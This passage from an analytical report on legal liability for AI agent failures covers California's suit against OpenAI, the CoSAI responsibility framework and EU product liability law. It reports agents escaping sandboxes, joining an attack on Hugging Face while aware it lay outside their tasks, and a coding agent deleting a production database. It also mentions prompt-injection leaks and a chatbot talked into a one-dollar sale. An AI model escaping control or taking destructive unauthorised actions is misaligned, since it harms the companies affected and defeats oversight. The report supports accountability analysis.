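The other claim is for public nuisance, which in California means interference with rights shared by a community or a considerable number of people. The state contends that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and internet users outweighs any benefit to society.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop these practices, return money or property it obtained improperly and give up any profits from them. It also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would pay

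80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The court might count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. Even so, the orders could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. The penalties wouldn't compensate Hugging Face, just as Capital One's fine didn't compensate its customers. In California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta's office argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

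According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Bonta used this figure when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but these were not 80 successful attacks on other companies. The gap between 80 and 27 may be more useful to the state than either number, because part of its case is that OpenAI misled the public.

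California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI's improvements fell short. On 20 September, after the company had tightened its security, an agent in a training run reportedly escaped its sandbox and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for two hours until people intervened. Microsoft's safety system had likewise flagged the ShareLeak attack without blocking it.

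OpenAI had not filed a defence when the press reported the suit in mid-November, and no court had ruled on the allegations. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri suggests that the state has singled out the company for a problem that all the leading laboratories have recognised. He also says that OpenAI takes the problem seriously, has made an extensive and transparent effort to address it, and will keep working with Bonta's office.

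METR's list of incidents supports Pusateri's point that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI. But that point could backfire as a legal defence, because if every major laboratory had identified the problem, it is harder for OpenAI to argue that it couldn't have foreseen it.

OpenAI's technical report contains the start of a better argument, attributing the models' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Probably nobody predicted that combination. Blycha and colleagues, however, argue that the legal test is whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would come about, so an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the risk. That test would put OpenAI in a weak position, because agents had already reached the internet in May. But the test comes from negligence cases,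 most of those Blycha and colleagues cite are from Australia, Britain and Canada, and California hasn't sued for negligence.

### Whether anybody has to have intended it

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If a person had done what the agents did, prosecutors could have looked for intent in that person's messages. Here no human seems to have wanted the attack, so an offence that requires intent to break in would be hard to prove.

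METR, which had the transcripts, found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. This contradicts Fortune (2026), which wrote in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The agents' intentions matter for deciding how to train and monitor models, but they don't obviously matter for deciding who is liable, because nobody has proposed holding the agents themselves liable.

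California's claims seem designed to avoid having to show that OpenAI intended the unauthorised access. The state accuses OpenAI of "causing or allowing" it, and a company can allow something without wanting it. The state also says that OpenAI acted knowingly, because it allegedly knew that it was testing dangerous models without enough protection, which people at OpenAI did decide to do. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," as Wells (2026) reported in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* for The Wall Street Journal. A California statute also limits the defence that an AI acted autonomously.

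Blycha and colleagues consider it an open question whether whoever deploys an agent should be liable for the harm it does, however careful they were. Such a rule would probably be easiest to apply to a company like OpenAI, which both built and ran the agents. When a customer runs the agent, the model provider can't be sure whether it would be liable. In a filing for its stock market listing in November 2026, which Blycha and colleagues quote, Anthropic warned investors that it might face claims over its agents' actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent".

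## An industry attempt at a complete division: the Coalition for Secure AI's framework

Anthropic's warning to investors was about agents that a customer had configured, deployed or supervised. In its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) tries to settle in advance who is responsible for such agents and for every other part of an AI system. CoSAI's governing board approved the framework on 26 May 2026.

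According to CoSAI's (2026) announcement, the contributors came from companies on different sides of these disputes, including Cisco, ServiceNow, Meta, IBM and Anthropic. But the framework isn't a formal standard and doesn't necessarily reflect the views of every member. Anthropic's staff could therefore help produce a document that assigns duties to model providers without committing Anthropic to any of them.

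### Layers, roles and operating models

CoSAI starts from three layers like Microsoft's. It widens the usage layer to cover an organisation's legal duties, and adds separate layers for data and for the model provider:

| Layer | What it covers | In the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Policies, legal duties, staff training | The shop's decision to let the assistant issue refunds |
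| Information | Data the system reads, and staff use of outside AI tools | Order records and the returns policy |
| Application | The product built on the model, including its tools | The assistant and its connection to the refund function |
| Platform | The machines and services that run the model | The cloud company's servers |
| Model provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | The company whose model writes the replies |

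CoSAI gives SR 11-7, the letter on model risk, as its example of a top-layer duty for banks. Regulators had replaced that letter more than five weeks before CoSAI approved the framework. A bank could still use the layer, but it would first have to find out which duties apply to it.

CoSAI then describes eight roles. Four are familiar: the model provider, platform provider, application developer and data provider. CoSAI splits the deployer into the people who use a system and the people who govern it. It also adds a "model serving" role, for whoever runs the software that returns a model's answers, and an agent platform provider, which supplies the software in which agents plan and use tools. Separating model serving from the model provider's role is an improvement because Anthropic's faults in 2025 were in the serving, though Anthropic filled both roles. The payments company behind the shop's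 refund function doesn't clearly fit any of these roles.

However, most of the framework's responsibility matrices have only five columns, with no separate column for model serving or the data provider. A company that supplies documents has duties in the list of roles, such as tracking where its data came from, but is never the accountable party in a matrix.

The four operating models are based on those of cloud computing. In AI-SaaS, the customer uses a finished product such as ChatGPT. In AI-PaaS, the customer builds an application on a hosted model, and in Agent-PaaS, it builds agents on a managed platform. In IaaS, the customer runs a model itself on rented machines. The five layers and four operating models form a table of 20 cells, and CoSAI marks the customer's part as "shared" in 11 of them. Only four of the 30 cells in Microsoft's cloud matrix were shared, though each of its rows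 covers a single task, while each of CoSAI's covers a whole layer.

The overview lists the provider's part as "provider-managed" in all 20 cells, including seven where CoSAI says the customer has full accountability. Taken literally, this means both the provider and the customer own an application that the customer runs on rented machines. An appendix suggests CoSAI meant that the customer owns the application and the provider runs the login and control systems underneath it. The overview is therefore not much use alone, and readers need the component tables to see who does what.

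### One accountable party per component

CoSAI's central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, though others may do the work or support it. Four matrices in the appendix apply the rule to 17 components, and all 17 rows obey it:

| Accountable party | Components | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying organisation | 7 | Usage policy, identity and access management |
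| Model provider or AI service provider | 5 | Content filtering, model safety |
| Application developer | 4 | Application safety systems, integration security |
| Platform provider | 1 | Computing infrastructure |
| Agent platform provider | 0 | None |

The case for dividing a system this finely is that it changes what people have to agree on after a failure. CoSAI gives the example of a customer-facing chatbot with access to a database of personal data. An attacker gets past its guardrails with prompt injection, and the chatbot reveals the data. Each of four parties answers for its own part:

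- The model provider answers for how easily the base model falls for prompt injection, and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping customers' processes apart, which limit the damage.
- The application developer answers for guardrails, input checks and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data.
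- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could read, and having a plan for incidents.

Without such a division, CoSAI expects the model provider to blame the configuration, the cloud provider to blame its customer and the application team to blame the model. The division lets them ask instead which controls failed and who must repair each one. Four teams can then start work at once, without any of them having to admit that the whole leak was its fault. At PocketOS, a half-hour repair didn't begin for two days, so naming an owner for each repair could help a lot even if nobody ever agrees on blame. The cloud's history also supports the approach, because "shared" patching turned out to be two separate jobs, each with one owner.

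The example doesn't divide responsibility as cleanly as it seems to, though. No model provider can fully prevent prompt injection, so the provider's part fails in every successful attack. The developer's duty also depends on the deployer's. If the deployer never said that the database was off limits, it is unclear whether the developer's access controls failed. A written data policy would settle that, which is a point in CoSAI's favour.

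CoSAI says two chatbots made unwanted promises for the same reason, which is that nobody at either company had clearly taken charge of what the chatbot could promise. One chatbot was Air Canada's. The other belonged to a car dealership, and a customer manipulated it into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The explanation is plausible, but Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal's decision can't confirm it. CoSAI also lists hallucinations and consumer privacy as outside its project's scope, which is odd because the framework discusses Air Canada's chatbot and a leak of personal data.

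Accountability also works differently between companies than within one. For application safety systems, CoSAI makes the developer accountable and the customer's organisation responsible, so the developer answers for work that its customer does. A manager who answers for a subordinate's work can order the subordinate to do it properly, but a software company can only require this in the contract or design the product so that the customer can't easily get it wrong.

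### Where two parties answer

Elsewhere in the document CoSAI follows its rule less strictly. One table sets out the evidence that each layer's accountable party should keep, such as audit reports and test results. For three of the five layers, it lists two accountable parties:

| Layer | Accountable parties |
|---|---|
| Information | Deploying organisation and model provider |
| Application | Application developer and agent platform provider |
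| Platform | Platform provider and model provider |

The overlap in the platform layer disappears once the layer is broken into components, because the platform provider answers for computing and the model provider for the model's safety. Much the same is true of the information layer, but not of the application layer. There, the component matrices make the application developer accountable for everything, and the agent platform provider only "supports" all 12 components for which it has a column. A company that sells an agent platform is therefore accountable according to one table but accountable for nothing according to the others.

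Another table assigns responsibility for the text that reaches a model. It covers seven kinds of text, such as the user's input and the developer's instructions, under three operating models. Of its 21 cells, 20 have a single owner. CoSAI marks the remaining cell as "shared". That cell is for documents that an application on a managed platform retrieves for the model to read, which can carry indirect prompt injections.

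Responsibility for the same text can also pass from one party to another. In PipeLeak, a stranger typed instructions into a lead form. CoSAI assigns responsibility for user input to the customer in every operating model, so the customer would at first have been responsible for the text. The agent later retrieved it from the customer database. In a finished product, CoSAI assigns responsibility for retrieved documents to the application developer. If Agentforce counts as a finished product, as CoSAI classifies Salesforce's Einstein, responsibility for the text would then have passed to Salesforce.

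On a platform such as Copilot Studio, the customer owns both the user's input and the agent's instructions. The ShareLeak flaw was in how Copilot Studio joined the two. No row clearly covers that step, but Microsoft still accepted the fault as its own.

### Accountability by level of autonomy

CoSAI has agents change hands, in effect, as they become more independent. It adapted a scale that the engineering body SAE devised for self-driving cars, with six levels from L0 to L5:

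| Level | What the person does | CoSAI's example | Who is accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Does all the work, using information from the system | Search | User or organisation |
| L1 | Starts each action | Code completion | User or organisation |
| L2 | Approves a plan before the agent acts | Drafting a document | Application developer |
| L3 | Watches while the agent works within limits | Automated testing | Application developer |
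| L4 | Steps in only for exceptions | Scheduled reports | Application developer and agent platform provider |
| L5 | Reviews the results afterwards | Research agents | Application developer and agent platform provider |

The reasoning behind the scale is sensible, because it is fair to hold someone responsible for an agent's actions if they start every one, but not if they see only the results. At L4 and L5, the organisation is still accountable for setting the agent's boundaries and for having a way to intervene.

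The change at L2 is harder to defend. An employee at that level reads a plan and approves it, yet accountability for the agent's behaviour moves to the developer. That makes sense if the product hid something important, such as a file edit that would run a program. But if the employee understood a bad plan and approved it, the organisation seems at least as much to blame as the developer.

The scale also assumes that an agent stays at its level. The deploying organisation has to classify each agent, but it may know only what the product is supposed to do. If Crane is right that Cursor's Plan Mode was on, PocketOS's agent was at L2 by design, because it should have waited for approval. But it behaved like an agent at L3 or above. Whoever assigns accountability by level then has to choose between the level the developer advertised and the level at which the agent acted.

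CoSAI's "shared accountability" at L4 and L5 openly departs from its rule. An agent's choice at those levels depends on the model, the planning software and the developer's settings, and a record of the choice may not show which of them mattered most. CoSAI doesn't say how the two companies should split the accountability, but it recommends that customers of L5 agents get contract terms covering those agents' decisions.

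Human intervention has limits too. CoSAI requires every autonomous agent to have an immediate override. Its example table gives ten seconds as the response time for halting an agent after a safety violation, but PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. An override can stop an agent that keeps doing damage, but a single irreversible command needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on anybody reacting.

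The records that the framework requires may prove more useful than its levels. CoSAI wants companies to log messages between agents, human overrides, attempts to cross a boundary, and each tool call with its parameters. Such a log could have shown whether Plan Mode was on at PocketOS, which is still in dispute. At L2 and L3, CoSAI also wants companies to test overrides quarterly, and at L4 and L5, to test the off switch monthly or after each deployment.

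### Whether to divide further

CoSAI could remove some of these overlaps with a more detailed table. For a retrieved document, for example, the supplier could answer for the contents, the customer for choosing the source, the platform provider for fetching the right document, and the developer for marking it as untrusted. Each job would then have one owner, but all four could do their jobs well and the model could still follow a hostile sentence that the supplier had missed. That failure happens when the model processes the document together with the model's own instructions, and none of the four jobs covers that step.

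Splitting components also increases the number of combinations in which something can go wrong. CoSAI's 17 components can form

17 × 16 ÷ 2 = 136

pairs. If CoSAI split each component in two, there would be 34 components and

34 × 33 ÷ 2 = 561

pairs. Most of these pairs would never affect each other, but people often learn which ones do only after a failure.

A defender of the rule can answer that a connection between components is also a component and can have its own owner. CoSAI already lists "integration security" and makes the application developer accountable for it. The developer chose the model, the data sources and the tools, so it is well placed to test them together. This would keep one accountable party for each failure, but the developer would have to answer for interactions with a model it can't inspect. The Hamm court accepted a similar result when it held Aesthetify responsible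 for a chatbot that a contractor had built. I think this is the best way to save the rule, though it means deciding who should carry the risk without determining who was at fault.

But it works only if somebody put the combination together, and no developer designed a system out of Context.ai's office suite and Vercel's hosting service. CoSAI's framework does make an organisation accountable for detecting AI tools that its staff use without approval, so Vercel would have been accountable for not finding the app. That is an improvement on the cloud matrices, but the breach depended on three weaknesses in combination, and the framework has no row assigning responsibility for such a combination.

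### The PocketOS deletion, component by component

The PocketOS deletion is a good test of the framework because four companies could each have prevented the loss. Anthropic, Cursor and PocketOS fit CoSAI's roles easily, but Railway is harder to place. CoSAI defines a platform provider as a company that supplies infrastructure or services for hosting, training or running AI models, and Railway hosted a database. The table below treats it as a platform provider anyway.

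| What failed | Closest entry in the framework | Accountable party |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete a volume | Model safety; behaviour at the agent's autonomy level | Anthropic and Cursor |
| Cursor let the command run | Application safety systems | Cursor |
| The token could delete volumes | Identity and access management | PocketOS |
| The agent could read the file with the token | Rules on which data agents may access | PocketOS |
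| Railway's API had no confirmation or delay | None | None |
| Deleting the volume deleted its backups | None | None |
| PocketOS had no recent copy of its own | None | None |
| Recovery took two days to begin | Incident plans; notice of platform incidents | PocketOS and Railway |

Three of the eight failures have one accountable party, two have several and three have none. Other readers might match some failures to different entries, but the gaps would probably remain. The framework has no entries for delayed deletion or separate backups, the two safeguards that would have limited the loss whatever the agent did. Both are ordinary cloud safeguards, and CoSAI meant its framework to extend the cloud's division of responsibility, under which PocketOS is responsible for its own data. That would make PocketOS accountable for keeping a copy, but it wouldn't make Railway accountable for the missing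 delay in its API.

The identity matrix clearly makes PocketOS accountable for the token and the platform provider responsible for doing the work. This is unsatisfying because only Railway could have offered a token limited to managing domains. CoSAI does tell platform providers, in its list of roles, to supply robust tools for controlling access, so Railway has a duty here even though PocketOS is accountable for the result.

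A matrix can't easily avoid this, because it assigns duties before anybody knows what will go wrong. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang et al., 2025) contrasts this role-based attribution with attribution by cause. Under the version of causal attribution that resembles negligence, a party is responsible if it caused the damage and should have foreseen and avoided it. Railway plausibly meets both conditions, since the missing delay would have saved the data and Railway had already built one for its dashboard. Causal attribution can therefore hold Railway responsible where the matrix doesn't, but only after the loss.

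Even when a row names one company as accountable, that company doesn't necessarily have to pay. CoSAI says its framework doesn't define consequences, and leaves liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and each organisation's own policies. It advises companies to specify the consequences in their contracts at each boundary between layers. If Cursor was accountable for the command and PocketOS for the token, the framework offers no way to decide how much of the rental firms' losses from that Saturday each should pay.

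### Other ways to divide the work

Several other groups have tried to divide responsibility for AI security, and their divisions differ. Manral's two-party proposal of 2023 lets the provider of a hosted model supply some of the controls on prompts and leaves the rest to the user. For a finished product, it makes the user responsible for application security and much of the prompt filtering. CoSAI makes the provider responsible for a finished product's design and safety systems, much as cloud matrices do. The two disagree about finished products, which ought to be the easiest case, although Manral's wording may be a mistake.

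Manral may have made another mistake about rented infrastructure. He makes the user responsible for securing the physical machines, which belong to the provider. In the cloud, this is one of the few tasks that everyone agrees is the provider's.

Mike Privette, who founded Return on Security, maintains a larger matrix on GitHub called the *AI Security Shared Responsibility Model*. It covers eight AI deployment models and 16 areas of security, which makes 128 cells. PointGuard's count of nearly 100 control areas, 30 of them shared, matches neither this version nor an earlier one with four deployment models. PointGuard may have counted an intermediate version, since eight deployment models and the 12 areas that Privette calls traditional would make 96 cells.

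Privette gives AI coding assistants and agents separate columns, and adds areas such as agent governance and the security of generated code. This makes it easier for a company like PocketOS to find itself in the table, though perhaps in more than one column. Cursor is a coding assistant that can also act as an agent, so it could belong in two columns with different duties.

One of Privette's principles, that more control means more responsibility, gives a different answer from CoSAI's on who was responsible for the PocketOS token. Railway controlled which permissions a token could have, so Railway would be responsible for offering narrower ones, and PocketOS for choosing among them. This fits the facts better than making PocketOS responsible for both. But the principle is less helpful for prompt injection, where no party has full control. Privette describes the matrix as a starting point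 for planning, with less technical depth than other frameworks.

The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 assigns duties by role. A company works out which roles it fills and takes on the duties of each, so it doesn't have to find a cell for every component. This suits a company such as Microsoft, which fills several roles at once. It would help a company such as Railway less, because Railway must first work out whether it has a role in the AI system at all.

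AWS's cloud model helped establish this approach, but according to CoSAI, AWS had published no AI equivalent when the coalition approved its framework in May 2026. An Amazon employee was among the framework's reviewers.

### What 272 experts thought

Each of these tables records the judgement of a small group of writers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries a broader version of the question. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

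The experts considered 24 risks, from fraud to security flaws in AI systems, and rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they rated the responsibility of seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes three parts of responsibility: how far an actor should lead efforts against the risk, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how much it contributes to the harm.

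Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most of them. People affected by AI who may not use it themselves mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts thought that they and AI users were the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues describe users as having at most moderate responsibility and infrastructure providers as having comparatively little, but later say that both have moderate to high responsibility for many risks.

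CoSAI's matrices, by contrast, make the deploying organisation accountable for seven of the 17 components, more than any other party, and have no column for regulators. The matrices and the experts' ratings aren't directly comparable, because components differ in importance and CoSAI was assigning work inside a product rather than responsibility for risks to society. Still, a deployer could read the ratings as a reason to ask more of its model provider than CoSAI does.

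The experts agreed most about who was primarily responsible and less about who was moderately responsible. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it, though a supplement gives the second threshold as 50%. Even in a consensus with a median of 4, some experts could call an actor moderately responsible and others could call it primarily responsible.

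In written comments, one of the experts rejected the majority view that model developers are primarily responsible for security flaws, arguing that the vulnerability "is in the AI system" and that whoever deploys the model has to manage it. Another thought that only safeguards outside the model can help against prompt injection. On privacy, an expert with experience at a deployer thought that the deployer should be primarily responsible because it decides what data to collect, where to send it and how long to keep it. The researchers chose these comments to illustrate the range of views, so the comments don't show how many experts held each view.

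Saeri and colleagues warn that spreading responsibility widely can create an "accountability sink", in which everybody has some responsibility but nobody acts on it. CoSAI's rule is meant to prevent this. But the researchers also see value in several parties each adding a layer of defence, provided that developers and governments keep primary responsibility.

They think better evidence could settle some of the disagreement about who is vulnerable, but that the disagreement about who is responsible is largely about values. In their example, whether infrastructure providers should answer for harm that arises when many agents interact depends on how much weight to give to distant causes and on where in the supply chain liability ought to fall.

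## Who pays: European law, American law and commercial contracts

CoSAI's framework doesn't specify how much each company should pay when several have failed. The law usually treats that question separately from who should have prevented the harm. Capital One's fine, for example, compensated none of the people whose data the intruder took. A company can also owe compensation without breaking any safety rule.

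In the European Union, the AI Act sets out what companies must do to make AI systems safe, and a separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, determines who must compensate people harmed by defective products. How businesses divide losses among themselves depends mainly on their contracts.

### Who must do what under the AI Act

In the Act's terms, the application developer is roughly the provider of an AI system, and the furniture shop would be a deployer. Separate rules cover providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products.

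The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July, three days after publication, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The law firm's copy of the amended Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives these duties and dates:

| Party | Main duties | Apply from |
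|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Document the model, and tell developers who build on it what it can and can't do | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market then, 2 August 2027 |
| Provider of a model with "systemic risk" (Article 55) | Also attack the model in tests, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | The same dates |
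| Provider of a high-risk system (Articles 16 and 25) | Meet the Act's safety requirements, and make written agreements with suppliers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | Follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A system is high-risk if it serves a listed purpose, such as hiring or school admissions, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The Omnibus postponed the duties for listed purposes by 16 months, to December 2027, and the duties for products by a year, to August 2028. Most high-risk systems already in use by the date that applies to them will be exempt unless their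 design changes significantly.

A coding agent or a customer-service chatbot isn't normally high-risk, so the last two rows of the table would not cover most of the failures at PocketOS, Air Canada or Salesforce. The first row could matter more, because Article 53 requires a model provider to give a developer enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. But the provider doesn't owe this information to the shop that later deploys the developer's product.

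In the EU, which regulator supervises an AI system also depends on who made the underlying model. The European Commission's AI Office alone supervises the system if the same provider, or a related one, made both the model and the system, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). If the developer uses another company's model, a national authority normally supervises the system while the AI Office supervises the model.

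For high-risk systems, Article 25 also covers suppliers. The provider and any company that supplies a model, tool or service for the system must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, so the rule wouldn't apply to the maintainers of MCP's development kits.

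### When a customer becomes the provider

If the furniture shop starts using its assistant to rank job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The developer sold the assistant for answering customers, and the shop has changed its purpose to a high-risk one. The shop would also become the provider if it substantially modified a system that was already high-risk, or if it put its own name on one and no contract allocated the duties differently.

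The developer then stops being the provider of that system but must help the shop comply. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this help includes technical documentation, a list of known limitations and "failure modes", and access for testing. The developer does not have to provide any of it if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

That exception protects a developer from a customer's unexpected choices, which is fair, but it could leave the shop with all of a provider's duties and no right to the information it needs to meet them. In practice the shop would probably have to buy a product designed for hiring, which may be what the EU intended.

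Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider explicitly rules out high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service won't be enough if other material indicates that such uses are feasible and foreseeable, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). In that case, the developer counts as the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

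### What a model provider can foresee

A model provider can pass down the chain only the information it has. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the provider can't fully anticipate risks that arise only once a developer uses the model in a particular agent, with particular tools and in a particular setting. Risk management therefore has to continue after deployment, when the developer and deployer know more than the provider about the setting but less about the model.

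One example is an office vending machine that Anthropic had Claude run as a business. In the first trial, Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. Anthropic improved the system, and it did much better in the company's own offices. But at the headquarters of The Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Although Anthropic had supplied the model and watched it do the same job elsewhere, the new customers still found ways to exploit it.

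The example is good evidence that the setting matters, but weaker evidence that the losses were unforeseeable. Anthropic had already learned from the first trial that people could talk Claude into bad deals. Similarly, Anthropic couldn't have known that PocketOS kept a powerful access token in an unrelated file, but it could have known that its models sometimes take destructive actions nobody requested. That may be enough if, as Blycha and colleagues say, the law requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable.

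Gardhouse and colleagues also accept that some risks are best handled in the model. For example, stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable than asking every developer to add a filter. They are more worried about tool makers, which often fit none of the Act's main roles even though an agent's tools largely determine how much damage it can do. For tool makers, the Act relies mostly on the written agreements, which Gardhouse and colleagues doubt will reveal enough information.

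The Act also gives people no right to sue over a breach of its rules. Authorities can fine the company or take its product off the market, but a person who wants compensation has to use another law.

### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused damage, but not that its maker was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect.

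The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or on a remote server. Software developers, including those who make AI systems, therefore count as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

Several companies in the supply chain can be liable. The maker of a finished product is liable for its defects, including those that come from a component. The component's maker is also liable if the product's manufacturer had the component built in or agreed to its inclusion. *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* explains that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable for it, except for damage from a part the change didn't affect. A language model that drives a household product could plausibly be a component,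 which would make the model provider a possible defendant.

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. This defence makes less sense for software that its maker keeps changing. Under the new directive, a manufacturer can't use it if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. A company that replaces the model inside its product therefore remains responsible for what the new model does.

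The directive also makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, so the AI Act's duties could indirectly help a claimant.

If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes that defect or link unless the company proves otherwise. In an AI case, it may be impossible to reconstruct why a model took a particular action, and under this rule the company bears much of the risk from that uncertainty.

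An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim either, for example when a hostile web page uses prompt injection to take control of a household agent and the agent causes a fire. The manufacturer could still argue that people aren't entitled to expect an agent that resists every attack. Courts will have to decide how much resistance to expect from a technology with a known weakness that nobody can fully repair.

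### A claim for 10,000 euros

Suppose a family buys a heating controller run by an AI agent that is built on another company's model. During a cold week, the agent turns the heating off while the family is away. A pipe freezes and bursts, and the water does 10,000 euros of damage to their home. A court finds both the controller and the model defective.

Liability here is joint and several, so the family may recover the full 10,000 euros from either company. It sues the manufacturer, whose name is on the box, and receives the money. The manufacturer can then seek a contribution from the model provider, a claim known as recourse. National law governs how the two divide the loss. If it puts 60% of the responsibility on the model provider, the manufacturer can recover

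10,000 × 0.6 = 6,000 euros.

The manufacturer's final cost is 4,000 euros, leaving aside lawyers' fees. But it might not recover the 6,000 euros, for example if the model provider has gone bankrupt:

| Situation | Family receives | Manufacturer bears | Model provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies can pay | €10,000 | €4,000 | €6,000 |
| The model provider is bankrupt | €10,000 | €10,000 | €0 |
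| The model provider is a small company and the contract waives recourse | €10,000 | €10,000 | €0 |

The last row comes from a special rule for small software companies. When one sells a component to a manufacturer, the two can agree that the manufacturer won't seek recourse from the small company. The family can still sue the small company.

If each company owed only its own share, the family would get 4,000 euros from the manufacturer and have to claim the other 6,000 from the model provider. The family would wait while the companies argued about percentages, and might never receive the rest if the model provider was bankrupt. Under joint liability, the family gets paid first and the companies argue afterwards.

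The model provider has one particularly useful defence: a component maker isn't liable if the defect came from the design of the product around the component, or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave. In the example, the model provider could argue that the model worked properly and that the manufacturer should never have let it switch the heating off completely in freezing weather. That fits Gardhouse and colleagues' point about risks that arise only in a particular agent. If the defence succeeds, the manufacturer pays all 10,000 euros and can't recover any of it from the model provider.

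### What the directive leaves out

The directive compensates only natural persons, not companies. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes.

A family could therefore have a claim if an agent deleted the only copies of its photographs and restoring them cost money. PocketOS's bookings were business data, so the company would get nothing under these rules even if it were in Europe. The rental firms' losses would not be covered either.

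The directive doesn't cover pure financial loss either, which would rule out a claim like Jake Moffatt's against Air Canada. It also doesn't cover loss of privacy by itself, so it wouldn't compensate people whose records leaked through Copilot Studio or Agentforce, although data protection law might. Almost none of the losses in these incidents would qualify. The directive matters more for AI in cars, medical devices and homes.

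Liability is less clear when a chatbot's false answer leads to an injury. The directive counts software as a product, but not information, such as the contents of an e-book. If a chatbot tells someone to mix two cleaners that together produce a poisonous gas, a lawyer could describe the answer as either defective software or bad information.

The AI Act applies directly throughout the EU, but each country has to write a directive into its own law. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* lists the deadline as 9 December 2026. If a country misses it, its courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a consumer generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. The family's position could then depend on where it lives.

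National laws can also differ in substance after the deadline. For example, each country may decide whether a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would help little against a claim about prompt injection, which is widely known, but it might help with a new kind of failure.

### Contracts between businesses

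For a company like PocketOS, the first question is usually what its contracts allow it to recover. In the versions in force in 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Salesforce, whose terms also cover Agentforce, were similar in the parts that matter most:

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The service will largely match its documentation | The customer takes the service and its outputs "as is" | The service will largely match its documentation |
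| Limit on most claims | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
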